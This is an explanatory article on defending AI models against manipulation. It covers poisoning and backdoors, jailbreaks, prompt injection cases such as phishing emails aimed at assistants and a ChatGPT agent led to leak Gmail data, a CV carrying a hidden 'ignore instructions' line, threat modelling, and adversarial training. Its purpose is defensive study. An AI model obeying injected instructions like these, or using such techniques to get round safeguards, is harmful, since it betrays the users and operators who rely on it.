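# Adversarial training, threat modelling and access control as defences against the manipulation of AI models

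## How can an AI model be manipulated, and where does each defence act?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI models and defences against them. To build a model, a developer collects examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs fit the examples. Attackers can corrupt the examples, alter the weights, or write inputs that lead the finished model to a wrong or forbidden output. Three of the main defences are threat modelling, which means deciding which attackers and attacks to plan for; adversarial training, which makes the model harder to fool; and access control, which limits who and what can reach the data, the model and its tools.

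*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter or a face recogniser, from generative AI, which produces text or images. An attacker may want to make a system unusable (an availability attack), make it produce wrong outputs (integrity), or get at confidential information such as training records or weights (privacy). Generative systems add a fourth goal, misuse, which means obtaining outputs that the owner has tried to block. The taxonomy excludes break-ins to the servers that host a model, because conventional cybersecurity already covers them. Defenders still have to plan for these break-ins, since a thief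 who copies the weights can run and alter the model at will.

### Attacks from data collection to use with tools

An attacker can manipulate a model before training begins by tampering with the data it will learn from, which is called poisoning. Developers of large models gather text and images from across the internet, and a published dataset may be only a list of web addresses. An attacker who buys some of the listed domains can replace the content there, and anyone who downloads the data afterwards trains on the replacement. An early real case of poisoning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.

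Some poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In BadNets, a 2017 attack that Vassilev and colleagues count as the first of this kind, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the researchers had picked. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class.

A trained model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who can write to that file can change the model. NIST calls this model poisoning. It matters most where developers build on a model that somebody else trained, which is common in generative AI. Researchers have shown, for example, that an attacker can prepare a language model that appears benign at full precision but becomes harmful once a user quantises it, a routine step that stores the weights in a less precise number format to save memory. People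 who have openly released weights can also fine-tune the model (train it further) until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

Other attacks change the deployed model's inputs and leave its training data and weights untouched. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong. NIST classifies this kind of attack as "evasion". Researchers have made a vision system misclassify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, and have printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face recogniser or pass for another person.

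A jailbreak is a prompt a user gives a model to make it do what its developer forbids. One version replaces a forbidden word with a picture of that word made from keyboard characters, and the chatbot answers a request it refuses in plain English. Vassilev and colleagues trace hand-made jailbreaks to two weaknesses. Safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can process, so it may not stop a request in Morse code or a less common language. It also conflicts with other trained behaviour, especially following instructions, and role-play prompts exploit that conflict.

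In a prompt injection, a third-party attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process for the user, who is usually the victim. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 7 October that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails built to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, and its broader term "prompt injection" also covers users who override an application's instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a jailbreak as an attack that defeats the model designer's intent and a prompt injection as one that defeats the user's. This distinction is more useful than NIST's for choosing defences because it identifies whom to guard against.

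Manipulation does more harm when the model is part of an agent, a program that lets a model act through tools such as a browser or a mailbox. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a demonstration by Check Point Research. OpenAI ran code for different ChatGPT accounts in separate containers, but every container could reach the same internal service for software packages, and one account could read text that another had stored there. The attacker left instructions on the service and gave the victim a prompt or shared conversation that directed the agent to look there. ChatGPT answered the victim's question normally while retrieving data from the victim's connected Gmail account and sending it to the attacker's session. The data at risk depended on which apps the victim had connected. OpenAI has closed that path.

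Model extraction means copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. Researchers have used ordinary queries to recover one layer of the weights of production language models, along with the models' undisclosed internal width. Querying cannot produce an exact copy of a whole model, according to the work that Vassilev and colleagues review, so attackers aim for one that performs about as well. They often want the copy for testing further attacks.

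### Why a language model has no boundary between instructions and data

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sequence contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and any email or web page that the application has fetched. The model computes which token is likely to come next, the application appends it, and the cycle repeats. Nothing in the computation marks which parts of the text are commands and which are only information to use.

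SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the form's contents separately, so that the database never interprets them as a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models have no equivalent fix. His example is a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV, and the model may comply because the employer's instructions and the candidate's text reach it in the same form. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can manipulate it into using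 its privileges for the outsider's benefit.

Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train a model to give less weight to instructions inside them. This training produces a tendency whose strength researchers can measure. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines the separation of instructions from data for single-turn models and gives an approximate measure that requires only the model's outputs. This is compatible with David C's argument, which is about guarantees and does not settle how often an attack on a well-trained model will succeed. It does imply that a designer should assume some attacks will succeed and limit the consequences by means that do not depend on the model.

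### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error. The attacker can then craft an adversarial image by routine optimisation, repeatedly taking a step along the gradient and trimming the change back to the permitted size. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide this case by whether the service returns a score for each possible answer or only the answer. Scores let an attacker estimate the gradient from queries. Even labels alone are enough to find adversarial examples against image classifiers, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. NIST uses "gray-box" for access in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights.

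Keeping the weights secret makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. Attackers can train or download a substitute model, craft a white-box attack on it, and try the result on the real target. Such attacks often work on the target too, and openly released language models can serve as substitutes for closed ones.

White-box access helps attackers less against language models than against image classifiers. Pixels vary smoothly, but text comes in discrete tokens, and changing one word can shift the output unpredictably. GCG, a well-known gradient method, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a 20-token suffix. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and find that skilled people routinely do better by trial and error, which hiding a chatbot's weights does not prevent.

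### Where the three defences act

Threat modelling produces a written statement, called a threat model, of what needs protection, from whom, and what the attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend. It doesn't block attacks itself, but it determines which other defences an organisation builds. If the threat model omits a threat, those defences will omit it too. For example, a team that lists only its own users as attackers will prepare for jailbreaks and overlook a stranger who attacks by email.

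Adversarial training changes the model itself. The developer generates attacks, ideally against the model's current version, pairs each with the correct label or response, updates the weights on those pairs, and repeats the cycle as the model changes. Because the protection is in the weights, every copy of them includes it. The protection is a matter of degree and depends on how closely the training attacks resemble later ones.

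Access control acts outside the model and does not make the model harder to fool. Ordinary software enforces rules on who or what may read, change, query or act through a resource, such as a training set, weights file, query interface or mailbox. Under the principle of least privilege, each user, program or agent gets only the permissions its task needs. For example, an assistant without permission to send email cannot forward a user's messages, even if an attacker manipulates the model into trying.

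| Attack | Question for the threat model | Can adversarial training act on it? | Can access control act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Who can write to the data sources? | Barely: only on a backdoor whose trigger the training attacks happen to hit | Yes, for data the developer holds; not for the open web |
| Tampering with weights | Who supplies, stores or can edit the weights? | Not in its usual form: whoever edits the weights can train the protection away | Yes |
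| Adversarial examples | Who can alter an input, and by how much? | Yes | In part: it can withhold weights and scores and cap queries |
| Jailbreaks | Which users want forbidden outputs? | Yes | In part: it can vet, limit or ban users |
| Prompt injection | Whose text reaches the model? | Yes | Yes: it limits what a hijacked model can do |
| Model extraction | Who would gain from a copy? | No | Yes: it can cap queries and withhold scores |

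### How researchers score a defence

The most common score for language models and agents is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack works. A test case for prompt injection usually pairs an ordinary task, such as summarising an inbox, with a malicious one hidden in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

An ASR means little without a description of the attack. Researchers prepare static attacks in advance, often as a list of prompts that worked on earlier models, and tune adaptive attacks to the particular defence. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares the two on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers then developed new attacks against that model on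 one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the strongest succeeded in 81% of cases. The model is old, so the figures don't measure how vulnerable current models are, but the gap shows how far a static test can understate a weakness.

Nasr and colleagues go further and give the attacker ample computing power, arguing that a defence is not secure if it can be broken in a day on rented hardware. This is the right standard for deciding whether a defence can be broken, but an organisation with secrets of modest value may reasonably ask instead how much breaking it would cost.

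The number of attempts also matters, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. ASR@k is the share of cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Across five malicious tasks, CAISI found an average success rate of 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success on every task, ASR@k would equal 1 − (1 − p)^k, and 25 attempts at 57% would almost always include a success. The measured 80% implies that success rates varied widely between tasks and that some tasks resisted repeated attempts. The average also doesn't reflect severity, since one of the five tasks was sending a harmless email and another was stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The right k depends on the setting. In a public competition that NIST helped to analyse, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models.

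For classifiers the usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs the classifier still gets right under the worst attack tried within a stated limit. For a classifier f and n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, it is

(1/n) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ],

where δ is the attacker's change, ε is the largest change the test allows, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For images, ε is often a cap on how far any single pixel may move. Nobody can search every δ for a large model, so researchers report the minimum over the attacks they ran. A published robust accuracy is therefore normally an upper bound, and a better attack can only lower it.

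Utility is how well a model does its ordinary work when nobody is attacking it. It should be reported alongside every robustness figure, because an agent that refuses all tasks has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but is useless. Vassilev and colleagues recommend evaluating utility and robustness together for each new defence. They also warn that results from different papers often cannot be compared, because the papers do not share assumptions or methods. For example, two defences with the same ASR may have been tested against attackers of very different strength.

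## How is a threat model for an AI system built, and how well does it match real attacks?

A team builds a threat model by answering a fixed series of questions about one system and writing the answers down so that others can check them. The procedure comes from conventional software security. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK*, for example, describes how to identify a product's critical components, rank the threats to them and recommend mitigations, using shared data on attackers' behaviour. AI systems complicate the procedure because text that a model reads can act as a command, and anyone who supplies training data can influence how the model later behaves.

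The support staff of a hypothetical retailer use an email assistant, which the retailer built by downloading an open-weight language model and fine-tuning it on past support tickets. The assistant reads the support inbox, queries the customer database and sends replies from the company's address.

### Assets, data flows and attackers

The team starts by listing the assets, which are the things worth protecting. These include the customer database, the assistant's credentials for the database and the mailbox, and the private correspondence in the inbox and old tickets. The weights file is also confidential, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. The company's email address is an asset too, because a fraudulent message sent from it will pass the checks that catch forged senders.

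Next the team draws a data-flow diagram, with a box for each program or data store and an arrow for each movement of data. They mark the trust boundaries, which are the points where data passes from a less trusted source into a more trusted part of the system. Email from anyone crosses one boundary when it enters the model's input. Customers' tickets cross another when they enter the fine-tuning set, and the base weights cross a third when they arrive from the supplier. The model's output becomes database queries and email to strangers.

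The diagram shows two things that are easy to miss in a list of components. A customer can reach the model in two ways, by sending an email or by filing a ticket that is used in the next round of fine-tuning. The database is also an untrusted source of text, even though the company owns it, because customers fill in some of its fields. A delivery note can contain hidden instructions, which the assistant will read when it looks up the order. It is easy to leave shared internal services off such a diagram, such as the software package service that the attacker used as a channel in the ChatGPT demonstration described earlier.

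The team then describes each attacker by goal, knowledge, capability and budget. For example, a stranger who emails the inbox may want customer records to sell. He can send as many messages as he likes at almost no cost, and he can hide instructions in the text or in an attached image. The team has to guess how much he knows, and it should guess high. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that ranks software risks, covers this in its Top 10 for LLM Applications. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary of the list, designers should assume that attackers can discover everything the application gives the model, including the system prompt and the descriptions of its tools. The team therefore shouldn't rely on a defence that works only while the system prompt stays secret.

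The other attackers differ mainly in what they have access to. A customer who writes tickets can try to plant a backdoor, but she can't see which tickets the company keeps and may wait months for the result. An employee can type requests directly to the assistant and may want records that his job doesn't entitle him to see. The supplier of the base weights, or an administrator who can write to the weights file, can change the model itself. A vandal may only want to run up the computing bill, and a competitor may want a copy of the model.

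### Listing and ranking the attacks

Teams check every arrow in the diagram against a standard list of attack types, so that they don't depend on what someone happens to remember. The best-known list is STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised for ordinary software. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For the email assistant they work out as follows:

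- Spoofing is an email that claims to come from the support manager.
- Tampering covers poisoned tickets and altered weights.
- Repudiation means that someone can deny having done something. If the assistant confirms a refund and the logs don't show which text prompted it, the company can't tell an employee's request from a stranger's hidden instruction.
- Information disclosure is a customer's record in the wrong person's mailbox.
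- Denial of service is a flood of long messages that keeps the assistant from its work.
- Elevation of privilege means using permissions that one doesn't have. Prompt injection belongs here, because the stranger can't query the database but the assistant can.

STRIDE is older than today's language models and gives no guidance on how someone would poison a fine-tuning set. For that, teams can use MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques and case studies for AI systems. MITRE is a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. The catalogue is better evidence of which attacks are possible than of which are common. In one case that NIST cites from it, researchers found a universal way to evade the security firm Cylance's malware detector. In another, researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection by training their own copy of its model and studying the copy. NIST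 notes that these were demonstrations by researchers and did not lead to attacks in the wild.

OWASP's lists serve a similar purpose, but a team may need two of them for a system such as an assistant that sends email. According to Invicti, the Top 10 for LLM Applications treats the model as part of an application, while a separate list, first published in December 2025, covers models that act through tools.

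The result is usually a longer list of threats than anyone has the resources to defend against, so the team ranks them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues for ranking them by cost, which should include people's time as well as computing. Attackers don't launch attacks that are too expensive, and developers won't build countermeasures to attacks that are unlikely to happen.

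A simple inequality shows how this works. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, G what a success is worth to the attacker, and c the cost of an attempt, labour included. An attacker who is after money will try when

p · G > c.

If an email with hidden instructions costs $1 to write and send, and the customer list would sell for $5,000, the attack is profitable at any success rate above 1 in 5,000. If the company trains the model to resist and the success rate falls from 10% to 1%, the same number of emails does a tenth of the damage, but the attack is still profitable and the attacker can send more. If the company instead limits each lookup to a single customer's record, worth perhaps 50 cents, the attack loses money even if it works every time. Quotas and identity checks raise the attacker's cost. This calculation doesn't cover attackers who want revenge or publicity, and it leaves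 out the company's own loss, which can be far larger than the attacker's gain. A team should therefore use it to estimate how likely an attack is, and then weigh that against the harm.

### A defence and a test for each attack

The team chooses a defence and a test for each attack it decides to resist, and sets the pass mark before testing. For the retailer, the result might look like this, with the most urgent threat first.

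| Attacker | Attack | Defence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger who emails the inbox; knows the system prompt; unlimited cheap attempts | Hidden instructions make the assistant look up customers and mail out their records | Limit each lookup to the sender's own record; have staff approve mail to new addresses; train the model on injected emails | Testers who know the defences write new attacks, with 25 attempts per task. Count the cases in which another customer's record gets out, and measure ordinary work alongside |
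| Employee with a login; can type to the assistant directly | Asks for records outside his job, or jailbreaks the model to get them | Database checks the employee's own permissions; log every query | Log in under each job role and request forbidden records |
| Customer who writes tickets; can't see which ones the company keeps | Plants a trigger phrase in tickets that may enter the next fine-tuning set | Record where each ticket came from; cap any one customer's share; review before training | Plant marked tickets, fine-tune a test copy on those that get through, and try the trigger |
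| Supplier or administrator; can replace the weights file | Substitutes altered weights | Verify a digital signature on the file; require two people for any change; test new base weights before use | Swap in an altered file on a test system and check that it won't load; give the testing team a base model with a known backdoor |
| Vandal; many throwaway addresses | Floods the inbox with long messages to run up the bill | Cap spending per day and processing per sender | Send a flood and check that spending stops at the cap while genuine mail still gets through |
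| Competitor; can only exchange emails | Copies the model from its replies | None for now: the copy is worth little and replies show no scores | None; reconsider if the company opens a public interface |

The last row records a decision to accept a risk. Anyone who later disagrees can see the reasoning and challenge it, which is harder if the team never discussed the risk.

A threat model goes out of date whenever the system changes. If the retailer gave its assistant a memory that lasts between conversations, the first row would need rewriting. Invicti points out that an injection stored in such a memory affects every later interaction that reads from it, so one successful email could keep affecting the assistant for months. A new tool, data source or base model also calls for a revision, as does an attack on a similar product.

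This work makes a claim of robustness testable. Testers can try to refute the claim that an outsider who knows the system prompt can't get another customer's record with 25 attempts at each task, whereas "the assistant is secure against prompt injection" is too vague to test. The table also helps developers set priorities. Its first two rows both depend on what the database will release, so a developer with a month available should probably begin there.

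A passed test covers only the attacker it describes, and the threat model's table has no row for an attacker nobody thought of. A language model can draft the table, but the draft may be long and plausible and still omit an attacker, and the team has no complete list to check it against. The team can, however, compare its assumptions with what attackers have done to other systems.

### What real attackers do

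Some of the best evidence on how attackers fool a working classifier comes from phishing. A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its commercial detector, which examines images of web pages and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. NIST reports that the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain samples. The attackers used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

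The slides for the researchers' talk give a different total, 9,000 uncertain samples in July 2022 alone, and neither account explains the difference. According to the slides, the vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training set, and the team then looked at a small subset of the rest. If the team examined only a subset, there may have been more than 100 adversarial pages, so 100 in 4,600 is not a reliable estimate of how often attackers try this.

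The sample is also limited because it contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. A page that fooled the detector completely would have passed as legitimate and never reached an analyst, so the sample would miss a well-optimised attack. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, but a successful attack that nobody noticed would be missing there too. When the researchers address whether real attackers compute gradients, they write in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)." The study does show that attackers use simple methods and that these methods cause problems for a modern detector.

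Fraud against face recognition looks similar. NIST reports that ID.me, which verified identities for several US states' workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, held up pictures of someone else or used deepfakes to claim unemployment benefits. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used various wigs to get fake driving licences through the checks, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

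A 2021 contest suggests why attackers can manage without optimisation. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied entirely on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last, so a ranking by speed would have looked different. Researchers who measure the effort of an attack only in queries leave out the attackers' time and skill.

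Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort. Many real products put several layers in front of the model. In the researchers' case study of Facebook's spam detection, early layers stop bulk attacks, including attacks that rely on many queries. The system also delays its verdict, so a spammer gets no immediate feedback. The researchers conclude that a threat model should describe the whole system. For the retailer, that would include the spam filter that an email must pass before the assistant reads it.

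The cap ε in robust accuracy, which often limits how much any single pixel can change, describes these attackers poorly. Someone who crops a phishing page or covers the logo can go far beyond that cap, because the page only has to fool its victim. A detector could score well on robust accuracy and still miss such pages. The cap is useful for comparing defences under identical conditions, but copying it into a threat model may leave a team planning for an attacker who doesn't exist.

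For the email assistant, this means that testers should try low-effort, hand-made attacks first, and that a defence which stops only those still has some value. Testers should also try attacks that take more effort. The phishing data are from 2022 and the contest from 2021, and AI tools that write and run code have since made expertise easier to get, so attacks that were once too much trouble may now be worth attempting.

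### Practitioners' votes and recorded incidents

A threat model could also draw on practitioners' views of the danger, but these have varied. Apruzzese and colleagues recall a 2022 research seminar that opened with K. Grosse's survey of people who work with machine learning. Those practitioners apparently did not see most of the attacks in the research literature as a problem, and seminar attendees from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". Four years later, the practitioners who vote on OWASP's list ranked prompt injection first, though it ranks much lower in the incident record.

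OWASP could make that comparison because the 2026 edition was the first to use incident data. ReversingLabs, a software-security vendor, reports that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that automated classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the records for one quarter. The project's leaders said they didn't want a single noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

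The two sources agreed closely on the disclosure of sensitive information, which stayed second. They also agreed on excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs), which rose from sixth to third. They differed most on misinformation (false output that a person or program relies on), which ended up seventh. According to Invicti, practitioners ranked it near the bottom, while it ranked near the top in the incident record.

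Prompt injection, by contrast, would have missed the top ten if ranked by incident count alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, but the low count could also mean that attackers make few attempts, that victims don't notice or report them, or that some attacks that began with an injection were recorded as data leaks. To tell these explanations apart, OWASP would need to know how many injections people attempt and how many succeed.

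The incident data also have limits. A vulnerability database lists weaknesses that someone found and reported, whether or not anyone exploited them, so it partly reflects what researchers choose to look for. A risk's rank depends on the other risks in the list. Improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth, and a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs attributes this to the other risks becoming more urgent. A team should do its own ranking and use the list to check for omissions, such as misinformation. The retailer's table has no row for misinformation because it needs no attacker, yet an assistant that mails a record to the wrong customer by mistake does the same harm as one that a stranger has tricked.

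### Does threat modelling improve security?

The main field evidence comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced threat modelling there in 2017 and described the work in *The Battle for New York*. They wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated a threat modelling technique in a working organisation before. Earlier experiments had mostly compared the output of student groups or used fictional scenarios.

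The researchers taught 25 of the organisation's 67 staff a method from military planning called Center of Gravity. Each person identifies the one asset their work most depends on, lists what it needs to function, asks what could disrupt each need and who could do so, and then writes a defence plan. Staff spent an hour in class and an hour applying the method to their own jobs. The whole analysis, including the plan, took 37 minutes on average.

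Those plans contained 147 measures. Participants judged a third of them to be new and another 31% to be improvements on existing defences. Two senior leaders reviewed the plans and thought 24 of the 25 would address the threats identified in them, though only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. After 30 days, 21 people said they had implemented at least one measure, and 20 were using ideas from the training in their routine work.

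Stevens and colleagues then examined 120 days of logs and reports for three of the measures:

- The organisation added a second login step to 80 accounts. Attackers from abroad reached that step on five privileged accounts and failed there.
- Technicians installed 1,331 sensors on machines that nobody had been monitoring. The sensors picked up 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical.
- A 24-hour trial in which outside researchers looked for flaws turned up three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server.

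The blocked login attempts are the most convincing result, because the second login step was new and stopped them. The 541 detected attempts are harder to interpret. New sensors on unwatched machines will detect something regardless of who suggested them, and nobody knows how many of the attempts would have succeeded. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of threat modelling from the effect of giving staff two hours to think about security and having managers who would act on the results. The participants were also volunteers, and the two reviewers worked for the organisation.

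Many of the measures were standard advice that the organisation hadn't adopted, even though it already complied with the applicable security standards. The researchers regard this as a finding, which seems right, and it suggests that much of the benefit came from noticing familiar gaps.

The exercise took little staff time, at two hours each for 25 people, or 50 hours in total. That total excludes the surveys, the work of carrying out the plans, and the time of the instructor, who had six months of university training in threat modelling, watched the staff at work for four days beforehand and sat through every individual session. One participant finished in 22 minutes but said that he would need much more time to develop his ideas fully.

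This is thin evidence for a practice that security professionals widely recommend. It comes from one organisation and one method, and none of the measures protected an AI model. Once the New York staff had spotted a gap, they could use well-tested remedies such as a second login step. A team that finds a possible backdoor in its support tickets has fewer proven remedies and will probably need more than two hours.

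## What does adversarial training buy for classifiers, and at what cost?

Researchers have tested adversarial training most thoroughly on image classifiers, where they can measure the attacker's power by a single number, ε, the most that any pixel may change. Even when ε is small, a strong attack makes an ordinary classifier get essentially every image wrong, while the best adversarially trained classifiers still get well over half right. However, each step of adversarial training takes several times as much computation, and the resulting classifier is usually somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. The protection is also weaker against changes unlike those used in training, and sometimes the training makes the classifier more vulnerable to them than an ordinary one.

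### The objective and how to minimise it

A classifier's loss on an example measures how wrong its answer is. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct label, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each example's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause, which gives the min-max objective:

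min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ for the classifier with those weights, and L for the loss. As in the formula for robust accuracy, the attacker picks a separate change δ, no larger than ε, for each of the n images xᵢ with labels yᵢ. Most of the work below uses the ℓ∞ limit, under which no pixel value may change by more than ε. For any given weights, the formula averages the losses that result from the most damaging permitted change to each image. The goal of training is to find the weights that minimise this average.

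Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network. Developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs towards a higher loss, and they run it inside the training loop:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Add a random change within the limit ε to each image.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. Trim any change larger than ε back to ε.
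4. Repeat the previous step until it has run K times. K is often 7 or 10.
5. Update the weights with an ordinary training step that lowers the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
6. Move on to the next batch and attack the updated weights from scratch.

In symbols, one attack step is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f_θ(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε).

The weight update treats the attack as fixed, although a different δ might be worst for the new weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily anyway. To check whether PGD was missing much worse attacks, they also started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different altered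 images with very similar losses. This supports the method but does not prove that the resulting network is safe, because a rare and far more damaging change could still exist.

### A linear example

A simple classifier might multiply three features by the weights (2, −1, 0.5), add the results, and answer "yes" if the total is positive. For the input (0.3, 0.2, 1.2), whose correct answer is "yes", the total is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.0. The margin is how far the total falls on the correct side of zero, which here is 1.0.

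An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.2 lowers the two features with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. This reduces the margin by 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.7, from 1 to 0.3, so the answer is still correct. With changes of 0.3, the margin falls by 1.05 to −0.05, and the answer flips. In general, changing each feature by up to ε can reduce the margin by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. An image has thousands of pixel values, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large reduction.

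Training has to increase the margin relative to the size of the weights, because doubling all the weights doubles both the margin and the amount the attack cuts from it. A training step on a "yes" example raises each weight in proportion to its feature. On the clean input, the three weights would rise in the ratio 0.3 : 0.2 : 1.2. The attack at 0.3 turns the input into (0, 0.5, 0.9), so the ratio becomes 0 : 0.5 : 0.9. The first weight no longer rises, because the attacker can reduce its feature to zero, and the negative weight moves towards zero faster.

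Suppose many such steps over a whole training set produce the weights (1, 0, 1). The margin on the same input is now 1.5, and an attack of 0.3 cuts it by only 0.6. The attacker would need changes of more than 0.75 to flip the answer, compared with about 0.29 before.

However, the new weights misclassify a different "yes" input, (0.4, 0.1, −0.5), even when nobody attacks. The old weights gave it a total of 0.45 and the correct answer, although an attack of 0.13 would have flipped that answer. The new weights give it a total of −0.1.

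### Why adversarial training outlasted other defences

The best attack on a linear model takes a single step, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy applied this idea to deep networks with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by ε in one step, and they trained networks on the altered images. One step is enough to fool an ordinary network. One that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits classified 99.2% of clean images correctly, but only 6.4% of images altered this way.

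But a one-step attack was too weak to use for training. With a large ε, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of altered images the attack produces, did poorly on clean images, and had no robustness to PGD.

Training on PGD gave better results. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck", the researchers trained with seven attack steps and an ε of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Their network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images. Network size also mattered, as very small networks trained on PGD learned to give the same answer for every image.

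The 45.8% figure applies to an attacker who has the weights. The defended network classified 86.0% of images correctly when the researchers crafted the attack on an ordinary network and transferred it, and 64.2% when they crafted it on a separately trained robust copy. Keeping the weights secret therefore adds protection beyond adversarial training, but these tests didn't include an attacker who refines images by querying the target.

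Many rival defences worked by hiding the gradient, for example by rounding pixel values or adding randomness. This stalls a gradient attack, but the adversarial examples still exist. The attacker can replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation, or craft the images on a substitute model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training held up because it leaves the gradient usable and trains the network on the images that a gradient attack finds.

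Later, stronger tests confirmed the difference. RobustBench, the public leaderboard described in *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, runs a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack on each model. In a listing from late 2020, the model from Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% accuracy under these attacks, less than two points below the original result. Four other defences, with clean accuracies between 89% and 94%, had between 0% and 1.35% accuracy under attack.

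### Robust accuracy today

The project's software package includes a newer list, with models up to 2024. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, generally accepts only models that have usable gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimisation while answering, because defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder. The table combines figures from the newer list with the 2020 entry for Mądry's model. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and its test uses half the ε.

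| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Best listed | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
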